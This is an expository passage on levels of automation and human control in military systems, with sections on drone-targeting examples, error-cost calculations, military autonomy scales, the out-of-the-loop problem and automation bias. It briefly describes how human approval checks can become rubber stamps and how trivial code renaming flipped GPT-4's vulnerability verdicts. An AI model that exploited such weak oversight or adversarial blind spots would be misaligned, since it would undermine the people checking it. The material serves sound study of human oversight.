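The ten-level scale mainly covered decisions and actions, so the two earlier stages needed their own levels. When acquiring information, a machine at a low level might turn a camera to follow a moving object. At a moderate level it might highlight the most important objects on the screen, and at a high level it might hide all the others. When analyzing information, a machine at a low level might project a vehicle's course a minute ahead. At a high level it might combine several measurements into one result, such as a label or a threat score.

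Suppose a small drone is searching a wooded valley for a rocket launcher, and its operator can pass the launcher's position to an artillery unit. The mission could have the following profile.

| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The drone flies a search pattern and its software sends back only pictures that seem to contain vehicles | High |
| Analysing information | The software gives each vehicle a likely type and a confidence score, and the operator examines the picture as well | Moderate |
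| Deciding | The operator decides whether to report a vehicle, without a recommendation from the software | Low |
| Acting | After the operator presses a button, the system calculates the coordinates, writes the message and sends it | High |

This profile is much more informative than a single level. Someone who looked only at the last stage would call the drone highly automated, while someone who looked only at the decision would say that a person controls it. The profile also lets a design team discuss each stage separately. The team might agree to keep the decision with the operator but disagree about whether the software should discard pictures.

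The stages depend on each other, however. If the software fails to recognise a launcher under a camouflage net and discards the picture, the operator cannot decide to report the launcher. If it labels a logging truck as a launcher, the operator starts from a wrong suggestion. In both cases the decision is at the lowest level of automation, but the earlier stages have already limited or influenced it. A rule that reserves only the final decision for a person therefore guarantees less human control than it appears to.

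One table also covers only one function. The drone has to navigate too, which means acquiring position data, working out whether it is off course, choosing a correction and moving its controls. It might do all four without the operator. A complete description of the mission would need a profile for each important function, and the designer would still have to decide how finely to divide the work, as with the Fitts list.

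### Choosing the levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a procedure in which a design team first asks what to automate. The team identifies the stages involved and picks a provisional level of automation for each. It then checks the effects on the people who will use the system and adjusts the levels. Next, it considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors, and adjusts the levels again. The team repeats these steps until it has a design it can defend.

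The effects on people come first and fall into four areas:

- mental workload, or how much effort the job demands;
- situation awareness;
- complacency, which here means monitoring the machine less carefully than the job requires;
- loss of skill through lack of practice.

Suppose the team considers automating the decision about the rocket launcher, so that the software reports it unless the operator objects within 20 seconds. The operator would have less to do when many vehicles appear. But the operator might not know why the software picked a particular vehicle, might stop examining the pictures closely, and after some months might be worse at telling a launcher from a truck. If tests with operators confirmed these problems, the team would lower the level of automation at the decision stage or change the display before continuing.

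The team would then ask how often the software mislabels vehicles and what happens when it does, which here could be artillery fire on a truck driver. The team would also check how easily the software works with the radios and the artillery unit's equipment. The software might be reliable enough for a map that analysts will check later but not for sending targets to guns.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied the procedure to future air traffic control. They favoured high levels of automation for acquiring and analysing information, if the equipment proved reliable. For decisions, they recommended a high level only where the risk was low. The same reasoning would support letting the drone search automatically and having a person decide what to report.

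Starting with the effects on people guards well against leftover allocation, but the procedure is weaker when its criteria conflict. Raising the level of automation for a decision may reduce both the operator's workload and their awareness, and there is no rule for weighing one against the other, so two competent teams could follow every step and choose different levels. The procedure also depends on measurements of workload, awareness and skill, which have to come from experiments with operators.

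### Endsley and Kaber's alternative

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, set out a taxonomy of levels of automation a year before the four-stage model appeared. They wanted it to apply to many kinds of task, from steering to planning. They were interested in the intermediate levels because these might keep operators involved in the work, which should improve their situation awareness and reduce their difficulty when the automation fails.

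Their taxonomy assigns four functions to a person, a computer or both: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
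| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

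The speed, heading and altitude modes of the MD-11 airliner are close to batch processing. The pilot decides on a heading and enters it, and the autopilot turns the aircraft. At the airfield, an operator who thinks of jamming, selects it and leaves the computer to aim and run the jammer would be working the same way.

This taxonomy is less detailed than the four-stage model about information, but more detailed about decisions. Monitoring covers both collecting information and making sense of it, so the taxonomy does not distinguish a drone that hides pictures from one that labels them. But it usefully separates generating options from selecting one. In a rigid system, the operator may choose only from the computer's list, whose contents the programmer has already decided. If the airfield's list contains "jam" and "close the runway", an operator who wants to telephone the neighbouring unit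 and ask about the drone cannot enter that choice.

The rigid system also shows why a level means little without the name of its scale. Endsley and Kaber place it at level 7, but on the 1978 scale it would be close to level 2, because the computer supplies the options and the person chooses. Someone who reads "level 7" in a specification could expect either a person who makes every choice or a person who is told of the action afterwards.

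Neither set of categories covers every design. Each of the four functions can be assigned in three ways, which gives 81 combinations, but the taxonomy contains ten. It also doesn't distinguish between requiring a person's approval and giving a person limited time to veto an action. A team that uses it for a weapon would have to add that distinction and specify when and how the computer reports.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

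For some functions, designers can use a calculation instead of general impressions about people and machines. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes one for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses how often each misses a real failure, how often each raises a false alarm, the probability of a failure, the benefits of correct decisions and the harm from wrong ones.

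A simplified version counts only the costs of errors. At the airfield, the function is now to judge whether a drone on the radar is hostile. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *m* the share of hostile drones that the person or machine misses, and *f* the share of harmless drones that it wrongly treats as hostile. C_miss and C_false are the costs of the two errors. The expected loss for each drone is then:

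p · m · C_miss + (1 − p) · f · C_false

The designer calculates this for the person and for the machine and picks the one with the smaller loss. Rearranging the comparison gives a rule. Automate if:

p · C_miss · (m_human − m_machine) > (1 − p) · C_false · (f_machine − f_human)

The left side is the airfield's gain from the machine missing fewer hostile drones, and the right side is its loss from the machine raising more false alarms. If the machine misses fewer drones and raises fewer false alarms, it is the better choice under the rule whatever the probability of an attack. If it misses fewer but raises more false alarms, the choice depends on how common hostile drones are.

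In an invented example, a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 10. The person misses 20% of hostile drones and the machine misses 5%. The person raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless drones and the machine for 3%. The left side of the rule is then 15 × p and the right side is 0.2 × (1 − p), which are equal when p is 1/76, or about 1.3%. The person is the better choice below that value and the machine is better above it.

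If 2% of drones are hostile, then 1,000 drones include 20 hostile and 980 harmless ones. The person misses four hostile drones and raises about ten false alarms, for a total loss of 498. The machine misses one and raises about 29 false alarms, for a loss of 394. On a quiet base where only one drone in 1,000 is hostile, there are almost no attacks to miss, and the machine's extra false alarms give it a higher total loss than the person. The same airfield could therefore be better off using the person in peacetime and the machine during a raid.

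Sheridan and Parasuraman noted that their method can also compare modes of automation. This is useful because a designer can combine the person's and the machine's judgments instead of choosing between them. The airfield could act only when both judge the drone hostile, which resembles the approval step at level 5. It could also act when either one does. If the person's errors are independent of the machine's, the losses per 1,000 drones are as follows.

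| Share of drones that are hostile | Person alone | Machine alone | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 120 | 305 | 27 | 398 |
| 2% | 498 | 394 | 483 | 409 |
| 10% | 2,090 | 770 | 2,403 | 457 |

With these numbers, the person alone is never the best arrangement. When attacks are rare, requiring the person and the machine to agree removes nearly all the false alarms. When attacks are common, the same rule is the worst arrangement, because a hostile drone gets through if either misses it. An approval step protects harmless drones but puts whatever the hostile ones are attacking at greater risk, so it is not always the cautious option.

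### What the calculation leaves out

The last two columns are accurate only if the person and the machine make mistakes independently, which they may not. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines this problem in software security, where one AI model may write a program and another may check it. The probability that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average error rates plus a covariance, which measures how much they tend to struggle with the same cases. If the same cases are hard for both, the covariance is positive and more flaws escape than a designer who assumed independence would expect.

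The same arithmetic works for a machine and a person watching for hostile drones. Suppose half the drones are easy to recognise and half are hard. The machine misses 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the hard ones, and the person misses 5% and 35%. Both miss the same 1.6% of drones, because most of the drones that each misses are hard ones. A designer who assumed independence would multiply their average miss rates, which are still 5% and 20%, and expect 1%. Knight and Leveson, whom Ghanem cites, tested 27 programs that people had written independently and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict.

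Ghanem also points out that independence is a property of a pair, and that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. This could make the approval step useless. If the operator approves every alarm the machine raises, the pair performs exactly like the machine alone. On the quiet base, the loss then rises from 27 to 305, even though a person still approves every action. One remedy is for the operator to record a judgement before seeing the machine's answer, but that takes time.

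The rule also leaves out time. A person who misses 20% of hostile drones with 45 seconds to look may miss far more with nine seconds, and a correct answer that comes after the drone has reached the runway counts as a miss. The designer can allow for this by measuring both error rates under realistic time limits. Ghanem's five criteria for setting a machine's autonomy are time-criticality, consequence, reversibility, how easily people can verify the result, and exposure to adversaries.

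Adversaries cause a more serious problem because they can change the numbers. Error rates come from tests on past examples, and an attacker will look for drones, flight paths and weather that the tests did not cover. Ghanem describes an example from software security, in which Ullah and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming reversed its answer in about one case in six. Newer models may be steadier, but the designer has to test them against someone who is trying to fool them. An attacker can also change the probability *p* by sending a crowd of cheap, harmless decoys. Hostile drones then make up a smaller share, so the rule shifts towards human judgement just when the operator has the least time for each drone.

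Finally, the rule assigns the same cost to an error whether a person or a machine makes it, and does not show who must answer for the error. Ghanem argues that current rules do not permit people to delegate accountability to a machine, and that people must also keep authority over the specification against which they judge the machine. In this calculation, the costs are part of the specification. If the airfield replaces its jammer with a missile, a false alarm may destroy a friendly aircraft, so the cost of a false alarm might rise from 10 to 100. The person is then the better choice until about 12% of the drones are hostile, instead of 1.3%, although neither the person nor the machine has become more accurate. Whoever sets the costs therefore largely decides whether a person or a machine does the job.

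## The armed forces' own scales of autonomy

An armed force that buys hundreds of vehicles is unlikely to calculate the consequences of errors for every function of each one. From the late 1990s, several military organisations instead wrote their own scales, for different purposes. British researchers wanted pilots to be able to hand tasks to a cockpit computer. The US Air Force wanted to track the progress of its research, a group of American agencies wanted to specify and test robots, and the Pentagon wanted to plan future vehicles. The scales all used levels, so their ratings look more comparable than they are.

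### PACT: what the pilot authorises

British defence researchers devised PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) for a computer assistant in single-seat combat aircraft. Each of its six levels describes who has authority over a given task.

| PACT level | Name | What the computer may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing; the pilot does the task |
| 1 | At call | Give advice when the pilot asks for it |
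| 2 | Advisory | Give advice without waiting for a request |
| 3 | In support | Give advice, and act if the pilot authorises it |
| 4 | Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action |
| 5 | Automatic | Do the task while the pilot monitors it and can interrupt |

PACT keeps the most important step on the ten-level scale, from needing a person's approval to acting unless a person vetoes it, and drops the levels that differ only in what the computer reports. As in a contract, the pilot sets a level for each task before the flight, but can change it in the air. A pilot might put firing weapons at level 0, planning a route around a new radar at level 3, and releasing decoy flares at level 5, because an approaching missile leaves no time to ask the pilot for approval.

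A PACT number therefore has meaning only when the task is named. That suits a pilot, but a research manager cannot use it to rank one aircraft above another.

### The Air Force's ladder for research

Managers at the Air Force Research Laboratory wanted such a ranking. Bruce Clough, an engineer there, published the laboratory's Autonomous Control Levels in 2002. An aircraft at level 0 is remotely piloted, and one at level 1 carries out a mission that people planned beforehand. Levels 3 and 4 cover aircraft that cope with faults and unexpected events. At levels 5 and 6, several aircraft coordinate and then cooperate in real time. Higher levels require a growing understanding of the whole battle, up to full autonomy at level 10. For each level, Clough described what the aircraft must be able to perceive, analyse, decide and do.

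The scale measures the aircraft's capabilities and leaves out what people do. An aircraft at level 6 might need a person's approval for every shot or for none. The scale also mixes self-reliance with teamwork. A lone aircraft that could search a valley for a week without contacting anyone would be hard to rate above level 4, because it has no other aircraft to cooperate with.

NASA planners who tried the levels for high-altitude science flights thought there were too many and that the differences between them were too fine. Clough did not believe that a higher level was always better. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, quote his view that the best method depends on the task and that "there is no optimal method for any task". They wrote for a NATO group on unmanned vehicles and advised using high levels of automation for rigid tasks and avoiding them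 in command and control, where programmers cannot foresee every situation.

### ALFUS and the washing machine

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, started a working group in 2003 to find common terms and measures. People from more than 20 government organisations spoke at its first workshop. The group's first partner was the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, then the Pentagon's largest planned family of robots.

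In Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, the group explained why a measure of human involvement is not enough. A washing machine needs no help during a wash cycle, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, because its job is simple and nothing unexpected happens inside the drum. ALFUS therefore rates a system on three axes:

- mission complexity, which includes time limits, the precision required, cooperation with others and the presence of an enemy;
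- environmental complexity, which includes terrain, weather, light, moving objects and radio interference;
- human independence, or how much of the sensing, planning, deciding and acting the system does without a person.

Engineers score several measures on each axis, such as the percentage of a mission that the system's own computers plan and carry out. The score for an axis is the weighted average of its measures. The group accepted that engineers could also average the scores for the three axes, but thought the result would probably be too simple to convey what a system can do.

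For example, suppose the washing machine scores 10 out of 10 for human independence and 1 on each of the other axes, while a robot that searches collapsed buildings with frequent help scores 2 for human independence, 4 for its mission and 6 for its environment. With equal weights, both average 4, so a rescue team would need the three separate scores to decide which one to bring.

Huang and colleagues also proposed that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between its demands on each axis and the vehicle's abilities. A commander could use this to see that a robot rated for open desert is a poor choice for a forest, even if it needs little supervision. By 2007 the group had renamed its central idea from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability".

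The framework is the most informative of the military scales and also the hardest to use. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the axes overlap, since having to consult a person can make a mission more complex. The group also considered how to measure the abilities that make a system independent of people an open question. Its work did find a place in industry standards. The members later formed a subcommittee on performance measures within the Society of Automotive Engineers, according to *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2004).

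### The Pentagon's four levels

The Pentagon's 2011 plan for unmanned vehicles, *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036*, has a much shorter scale. At level 1, human operated, a person makes all the decisions. At level 2, human delegated, the vehicle performs functions such as engine control once a person has switched them on, and the person does not perform them at the same time. At level 3, human supervised, both the person and the system can start an action, but the system must stay within its current task. At level 4, fully autonomous, people supply the goals, and the system turns these into tasks that it performs without human interaction. A person can still step in, though perhaps only after a long delay.

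The roadmap put armed drones at level 1 "for engagement decisions", because people decided both whether to use force and which target to attack. This rating applies only to engagement decisions, since a drone that holds its own altitude and follows a programmed route is well above level 1 for flying. The roadmap put some defences of crewed ships and bases at level 3 and noted that the United States had operated them for decades.

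### NATO's levels of access

NATO's standard STANAG 4586, which is meant to let one country's troops use another country's drones, also has five numbered levels. They describe how much access a control station has to a drone, though people sometimes mistake them for levels of autonomy. A station at level 1 receives the drone's data indirectly, for example through another headquarters. At level 2 it receives the data directly from the drone. At level 3 it can also control the camera or other payload, at level 4 it can fly the drone as well, and at level 5 it can launch and recover it too.

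A user's level of access to a drone is separate from the drone's autonomy. A soldier who steers a simple drone by joystick from take-off to landing has level 5 access, even though the drone has almost no autonomy, while an office that receives pictures second-hand from a highly autonomous drone that plans its own flights has only level 1 access.

### Rating one drone on five scales

In one example, a pilot flies a small attack drone by video towards a vehicle 10 kilometres away. With 500 metres left, the pilot marks the vehicle on the screen and authorises software to steer the drone into it. Ukrainian units have used such drones because jamming near the front often cuts the radio link. If the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the pilot steers for 380 seconds and the software for 20.

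| Scale | What it rates | Likely rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACT | Steering | 0, then 3 | The pilot steers, then authorises the software to do it |
| Autonomous Control Levels | The aircraft's abilities | 0 | It is remotely piloted for nearly the whole flight and cannot replan or cooperate |
| ALFUS | Mission, environment and human independence | Low, high, low | It has one target, among trees and jammers, and steers itself for 5% of the flight |
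| 2011 roadmap | Who controls the system | 1, then 2 | A person does everything, then delegates the steering |
| STANAG 4586 | The pilot's access | 5 | The pilot can launch it, fly it and see its video |

The zero and the five are both correct because they measure different things. A more troubling problem is that the same drone can have several defensible ratings on one scale. If jamming cuts the link 300 metres from the target, nobody can stop the drone for the last 12 seconds. A lawyer who looks at those seconds might argue for level 4 on the roadmap's scale, while a procurement officer who looks at the whole flight would say level 1.

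Suppose a second drone flies the first 380 seconds by itself and hands over to a pilot for the last 20. It steers itself for 95% of the flight, so by that measure it is far more autonomous than the first drone, but a person is in control when it strikes. Any single number for the whole flight doesn't show which function the machine performs, where and for how long, and for a weapon those details matter more than the average.

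### The Defense Science Board's case against levels

*Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy* (Grabowski and Rajkowski, 2013) examined more than 100 plans and strategies from the armed services and federal agencies. Only 14 dealt specifically with autonomy, although Pentagon working groups had debated for several years what the word meant and how to divide it into levels.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) urged the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy. Its task force had reviewed many of the studies the department had funded on these levels and judged them counter-productive. One objection was that a vehicle performs many functions at once, each with its own division of work between people and machines. A drone may choose its own route while a person approves every report it sends, so it is at two levels at the same time, and both may change during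 the flight.

The task force also thought planners had misread Sheridan. His levels described how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time. Planners had treated them as milestones in a development programme, each harder to reach and better than the one below. Planners who have to reach the next level will spend their money on what the computer can do. According to the Defense Science Board, programmers then neglected the displays that let operators confirm that a system was following the mission's priorities. The designs were brittle, working in expected conditions but failing in others, and the services had to fill the gaps with more people.

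Finally, the task force blamed levels of autonomy for encouraging fears of uncontrolled machines. It wanted commanders to understand that "there are no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

The point about simultaneous functions is a decisive argument against giving a whole vehicle one level. It does not count against PACT, which gives each task its own level, or against the roadmap's statement about engagement decisions. The claim that levels caused brittle and labour-intensive designs is plausible but harder to establish. The Defense Science Board reported that as many as 170 people could be supporting a single drone patrol. But it also reported that planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, while commanders came to demand 85 around the clock. It added that the services had rushed drones to war with little time for training. Those pressures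 would have strained even a programme that did not use levels.

The reassurance about full autonomy is hasty. Somebody launched the drone in the example and chose its target, but nobody can supervise it for 12 seconds. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012) itself lists "gaps between responsibility and authority" among the consequences of unmanned systems. The drone's pilot faces such a gap because they are responsible for a strike they can no longer call off.

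### Three views of a design

The task force proposed that designers examine every system from three angles instead of using levels. The first, the cognitive echelon view, covers three echelons, or levels of command: the people who operate a vehicle and its sensors, the leader of a section or team, and the mission commander with a staff. Designers list the mental work at each echelon and allocate every item to people, computers or both. The task force found that most autonomy had gone into the vehicle. Assigning dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets was still largely manual, though computers are well suited to it.

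The mission timeline view follows the work from preparation and take-off, through the main part of the mission, to landing and sorting the data. A computer might fly the route but hand over to a person when the plan no longer fits the situation. The third view covers five trade-offs that designers make, even if nobody notices them.

| Trade-off | What the designer balances | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
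| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions against resilience in others | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | The system keeps following a plan that no longer applies |
| Impact | Central against distributed decisions and action | Coordination costs too much |
| Perspectives | A close-up against a wide view | People get too much data and decide more slowly |
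| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Cooperation breaks down |

The US Air Force's Predator drone collected so much data that the number of analysts had to grow by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on the ground. This was a failure of perspective that a higher level of autonomy in flying the aircraft would not have fixed. But the Defense Science Board thought that automatic takeoff and landing could cut 30% of Predator's operating costs.

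The small drones that soldiers carried at the time illustrate what the three views let a designer decide. One soldier flew the drone and another watched the video. The task force thought existing software could plan and fly the search and pick out known types of object, so that one part-time operator could run several drones.

A designer using the echelon view would notice that the part-time operator may be busy when the patrol comes under fire, and might give the section leader a way to redirect the drones. The timeline view would show that a soldier still has to spend time launching and recovering the drones by hand. When considering fitness, the designer would ask what happens when the enemy arrives on motorcycles and the software can recognize only trucks. An instruction to raise the drone from level 2 to level 3 would not have led the designer to consider any of these problems.

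The framework is a good checklist, but it gives the designer no way to decide how much brittleness to accept in return for one fewer soldier. The task force acknowledged that balancing fitness would require a formal measure of brittleness, and Murphy and Shields asked for new ways to quantify the trade-offs. The framework is also harder to grasp than a scale, and even the report that introduced it swaps the descriptions of impact and perspectives in one of its lists.

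### The return of the number

In *Autonomous System Reference Framework and Early Design Decisions* (2014), Husar and Stracener tried to make the task force's framework usable. They drew ten requirements from the task force's report, including that the framework should replace levels of autonomy and cover changes during a mission. They also proposed a measure for comparing rival designs, because weapons buyers have to do this before anyone builds them.

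They plot machine automation on one axis and human interaction on the other, and draw an arrow from the origin to the point that represents the design. They call the arrow's length system autonomy, and a design whose arrow is shorter than a required length cannot accomplish the whole mission. If the required length is 1, a design with no automation needs 1 of human interaction. A design with 0.8 of automation needs 0.6, by the Pythagorean theorem.

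This shows the exchange between people and machines, which levels do not. But it treats human effort and automation as interchangeable quantities, the assumption that Dekker and Woods had criticized as a myth. Oddly, adding operators also increases a system's "autonomy" under this measure. It also gives the buyer a number, although an earlier report had told the Pentagon to stop looking for one.

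In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board still did not use levels. It preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities rather than autonomous systems, and sorted the technology into sensing, thinking and deciding, acting, and teaming. It also estimated when each ability would be available. Machines could already recognise objects, for example, but understanding a whole scene might take a long time. This scheme resembles the four stages of automation, with teamwork added, and helps a research manager decide what to fund. But the study's stricter definition of autonomy also sharply separated automated from autonomous systems, which is a scale with two levels.

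### Why people kept asking for levels

Task-by-task descriptions are accurate, but many people who deal with autonomous machines need a shorter one. *Autonomy levels*, a teaching page on robotics, gives practical reasons for using levels: owners want to know what performance to expect, different regulations may apply at different levels, and planners need to forecast what a system will do on a mission. A buyer can write "level 3" into a contract and reject a vehicle that falls short, which is much easier than rejecting one for striking the wrong balance between efficiency and thoroughness.

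Lawyers need categories because a legal duty either applies to a weapon or does not. In November 2012, four months after the task force's report, the Pentagon issued a directive that sorts weapons by the part people play in selecting and attacking targets. Diplomats also need categories, because countries with very different weapons can more easily negotiate over one boundary, such as whether a person must approve each attack, than over five trade-offs inside a design they are not allowed to see.

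So new scales kept appearing. The meaning of autonomy was still unsettled when CNA (2017), a US research organisation, studied its military uses. Kumar, Derenick and colleagues (2024), most of them at the drone company Exyn Technologies, proposed new levels for the industry, while admitting that people had been adding definitions since about 2002. Their levels, like the NIST group's, take into account the complexity of the environment.

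Others would borrow a scale from the car industry. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the airpower analyst Heather Penney calls the Society of Automotive Engineers' driving levels a good starting point. At levels 0 to 2, a person is driving and must supervise any automatic features. At levels 3 and 4, the person is not driving but may sometimes have to take over. The scale makes clear who is in charge, but it works well partly because it covers one main function, driving. A military drone also searches, identifies and sometimes attacks, and a level assigned to its flying does not show who controls those other functions.

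A buyer who wants to use levels can avoid much of this trouble by specifying a separate level for each task. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a prototype control station for several drones, with separate levels for allocating work among the drones, planning routes, analysing pictures and controlling weapons. A contract could likewise require the highest level for route planning and the lowest for weapons, and an inspector could test each one separately.

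## How automation changes the operator's performance

A buyer who specifies a level of automation for every task still doesn't know how well the operator will do the remaining work. People who monitor a machine often take over slowly or poorly when it stops working, because they have lost awareness and skill. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Automation bias occurs while the machine is still running, when it gives a wrong answer and the person accepts it despite available evidence to the contrary.

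### From controller to monitor

The classic account of the out-of-the-loop problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and cockpits. It examines how leftover allocation affects operators, whose remaining jobs include watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

Suppose an operator is supervising a drone on a long patrol while the autopilot holds the altitude and follows the route. Ice slowly builds up on the wings, and the autopilot compensates by raising the nose and adding power. After forty minutes it reaches its limits and disconnects.

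Operators can miss problems when they stop controlling the machine themselves. Bainbridge points out that people notice abnormal behaviour in the quantities they use for control but may miss it in others. Someone flying by hand would probably have noticed that the aircraft needed more power than before. The autopilot also hides the problem by correcting each small change until it no longer can.

An operator with nothing to do looks at the displays less often. Bainbridge, who like the 1951 report relies on Mackworth's vigilance studies, says people can pay effective attention to a quiet display for only about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An alarm can monitor the altitude instead, but somebody must then notice when the alarm stops working.

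The operator also loses track of the current situation. Bainbridge reports that plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they made predictions and decisions that they could use later. The drone's operator may have to act within a minute or two of looking up, without any of this preparation.

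Lack of practice also makes operators clumsier. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that a former expert who has only monitored for a long time may control the process like a beginner, because the judgement of when and how far to move a control fades without use. Knowledge of the system also fades.

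The operator then has to take over in unusually difficult conditions. The iced-up drone handles differently from a normal one, and the operator must work out whether its odd response comes from the ice or from their own rusty flying. Operators need more skill and a lighter workload than usual at this point, but they are out of practice and have more to do.

Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the designer installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose answer should count when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge suggests making the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient.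 That might work for planning a patrol, but slowing down a weapon that has to stop a missile within seconds would defeat its purpose.

For failures that unfold in a few seconds, she thinks only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers cannot build one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the system. For slower failures her remedies are practical:

- operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible;
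- trainers teach general strategies for solving problems, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault;
- automatic systems fail obviously, without a gradual decline that hides the fault.

Bainbridge expects the most successful automated systems to need perhaps the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely intervene. An armed force that automates to save on operators may therefore have to spend part of the saving on simulators. She also warns that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

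Her account explains the problem well but doesn't measure it. A designer also needs to know how much the operator's performance drops, and whether automating the flying, the analysis or the decision lowers it most.

### When the automation stops

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave participants a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach a decision. They varied how much control participants kept, and then the expert system failed. Participants with low situation awareness were slower to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control participants had kept, and Endsley and Kiris thought its most likely cause was a shift from working out the answer to passively receiving it. This fits the first steps of Bainbridge's account, though a short laboratory task cannot show the loss of skill that comes from months without practice.

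Endsley's later experiment with Kaber, described in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had less clear-cut results. Thirty people did a fast-moving control task at different levels of the researchers' ten-level taxonomy, and the automation failed several times. In normal operation, people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but those who had given up this role recovered worse after a failure. When the machine selected the options, participants reported less workload and had better situation awareness, but performed only slightly better.

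Operators who are more aware of the situation do not always resume manual control faster. An operator who doesn't have to make the decisions may have more time to follow the situation, but still be slow to take over after a period without manual work. A designer who measures only awareness could miss the delay.

In the same experiment, participants also performed worse when they and the computer both proposed options than when either did so alone, perhaps because they spent time comparing their own ideas with the computer's. Bainbridge describes a similar study by Ephrath, in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's too.

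In 2000 Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested several levels of automation on a simulated remote-controlled robot. More automation reduced the operators' workload and modestly improved routine performance. It also reduced their awareness, and they did worse when they had to resume manual control. These results fit the prediction from Bainbridge's argument and are directly relevant to an operator who lets a bomb-disposal robot drive itself down a road.

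Leaving one action to the operator may improve performance. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated targeting task in which pilots responded faster to what they were monitoring when they released the weapon themselves than under full automation. It also warns against turning an active controller into a passive monitor whom society will still hold responsible for the outcome. Other researchers have tried returning control to the operator from time to time, which requires reallocating work during the task.

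### When the machine gives a wrong answer

An automated aid can mislead its users without breaking down. Users make errors of omission when they fail to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission when they follow its wrong advice.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people each control one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The participants worked manually, with software that acted only after they approved its proposal, or with software that acted unless they vetoed it. The software's advice was always correct for some participants and wrong 5% of the time for others, and nobody told them which version they had. Requiring approval had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and the veto arrangement.

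For the airfield described earlier, this result favours the "approve" button over the "stop" button. But the study had only twelve participants, and their ratings of workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice as well as the level of automation.

When Cummings and Mitchell tested increasing levels of decision support for operators of several drones, they also found signs of automation bias among people using the veto arrangement. Unexpectedly, participants who received explicit recommendations and could also negotiate later arrival times at targets became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule, so the recommendations changed their goals as well as their performance. Participants tended to treat all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty.

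The best comparison of information aids with decision aids comes from Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). In a simulated command task, eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. An information aid listed the possible pairings and the relevant distances, but participants had to compare them themselves. Of the three decision aids, one ranked all the pairings, one showed only the best few and one recommended a single pairing. The aids were correct in either 80% or 60% of cases.

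When the aids were right, participants decided faster than they did unaided. When the 80% reliable aids were wrong, accuracy fell more with each of the three decision aids than with the information aid. This is probably because the information aid still required people to look at the distances, while a recommendation let them skip that step. At 60% reliability, wrong output reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. A fairly reliable aid also gives its users less reason to check it, which makes its rare mistakes more dangerous.

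This doesn't mean that information aids are always better. If an aid is correct in a share *r* of cases, the accuracy of the person using it is:

r · A_right + (1 − r) · A_wrong

A_right is the person's accuracy when the aid is right, and A_wrong is their accuracy when it is wrong. In an invented example, people using a decision aid are correct 95% of the time when the aid is right and 50% when it is wrong. With an information aid, the figures are 90% and 80%.

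| Share of cases in which the aid is right | Accuracy with the decision aid | Accuracy with the information aid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 88% |
| 95% | 92.75% | 89.5% |

The decision aid and the information aid lead to the same number of errors when the aid is right in about 86% of cases. Above that, the decision aid leads to fewer errors overall, but to more errors in which the person and the machine are both wrong. With a weapon, the human check is supposed to catch these errors. In 1,000 cases at 95% reliability, the person makes 25 errors by following the decision aid, compared with 10 by following the information aid.

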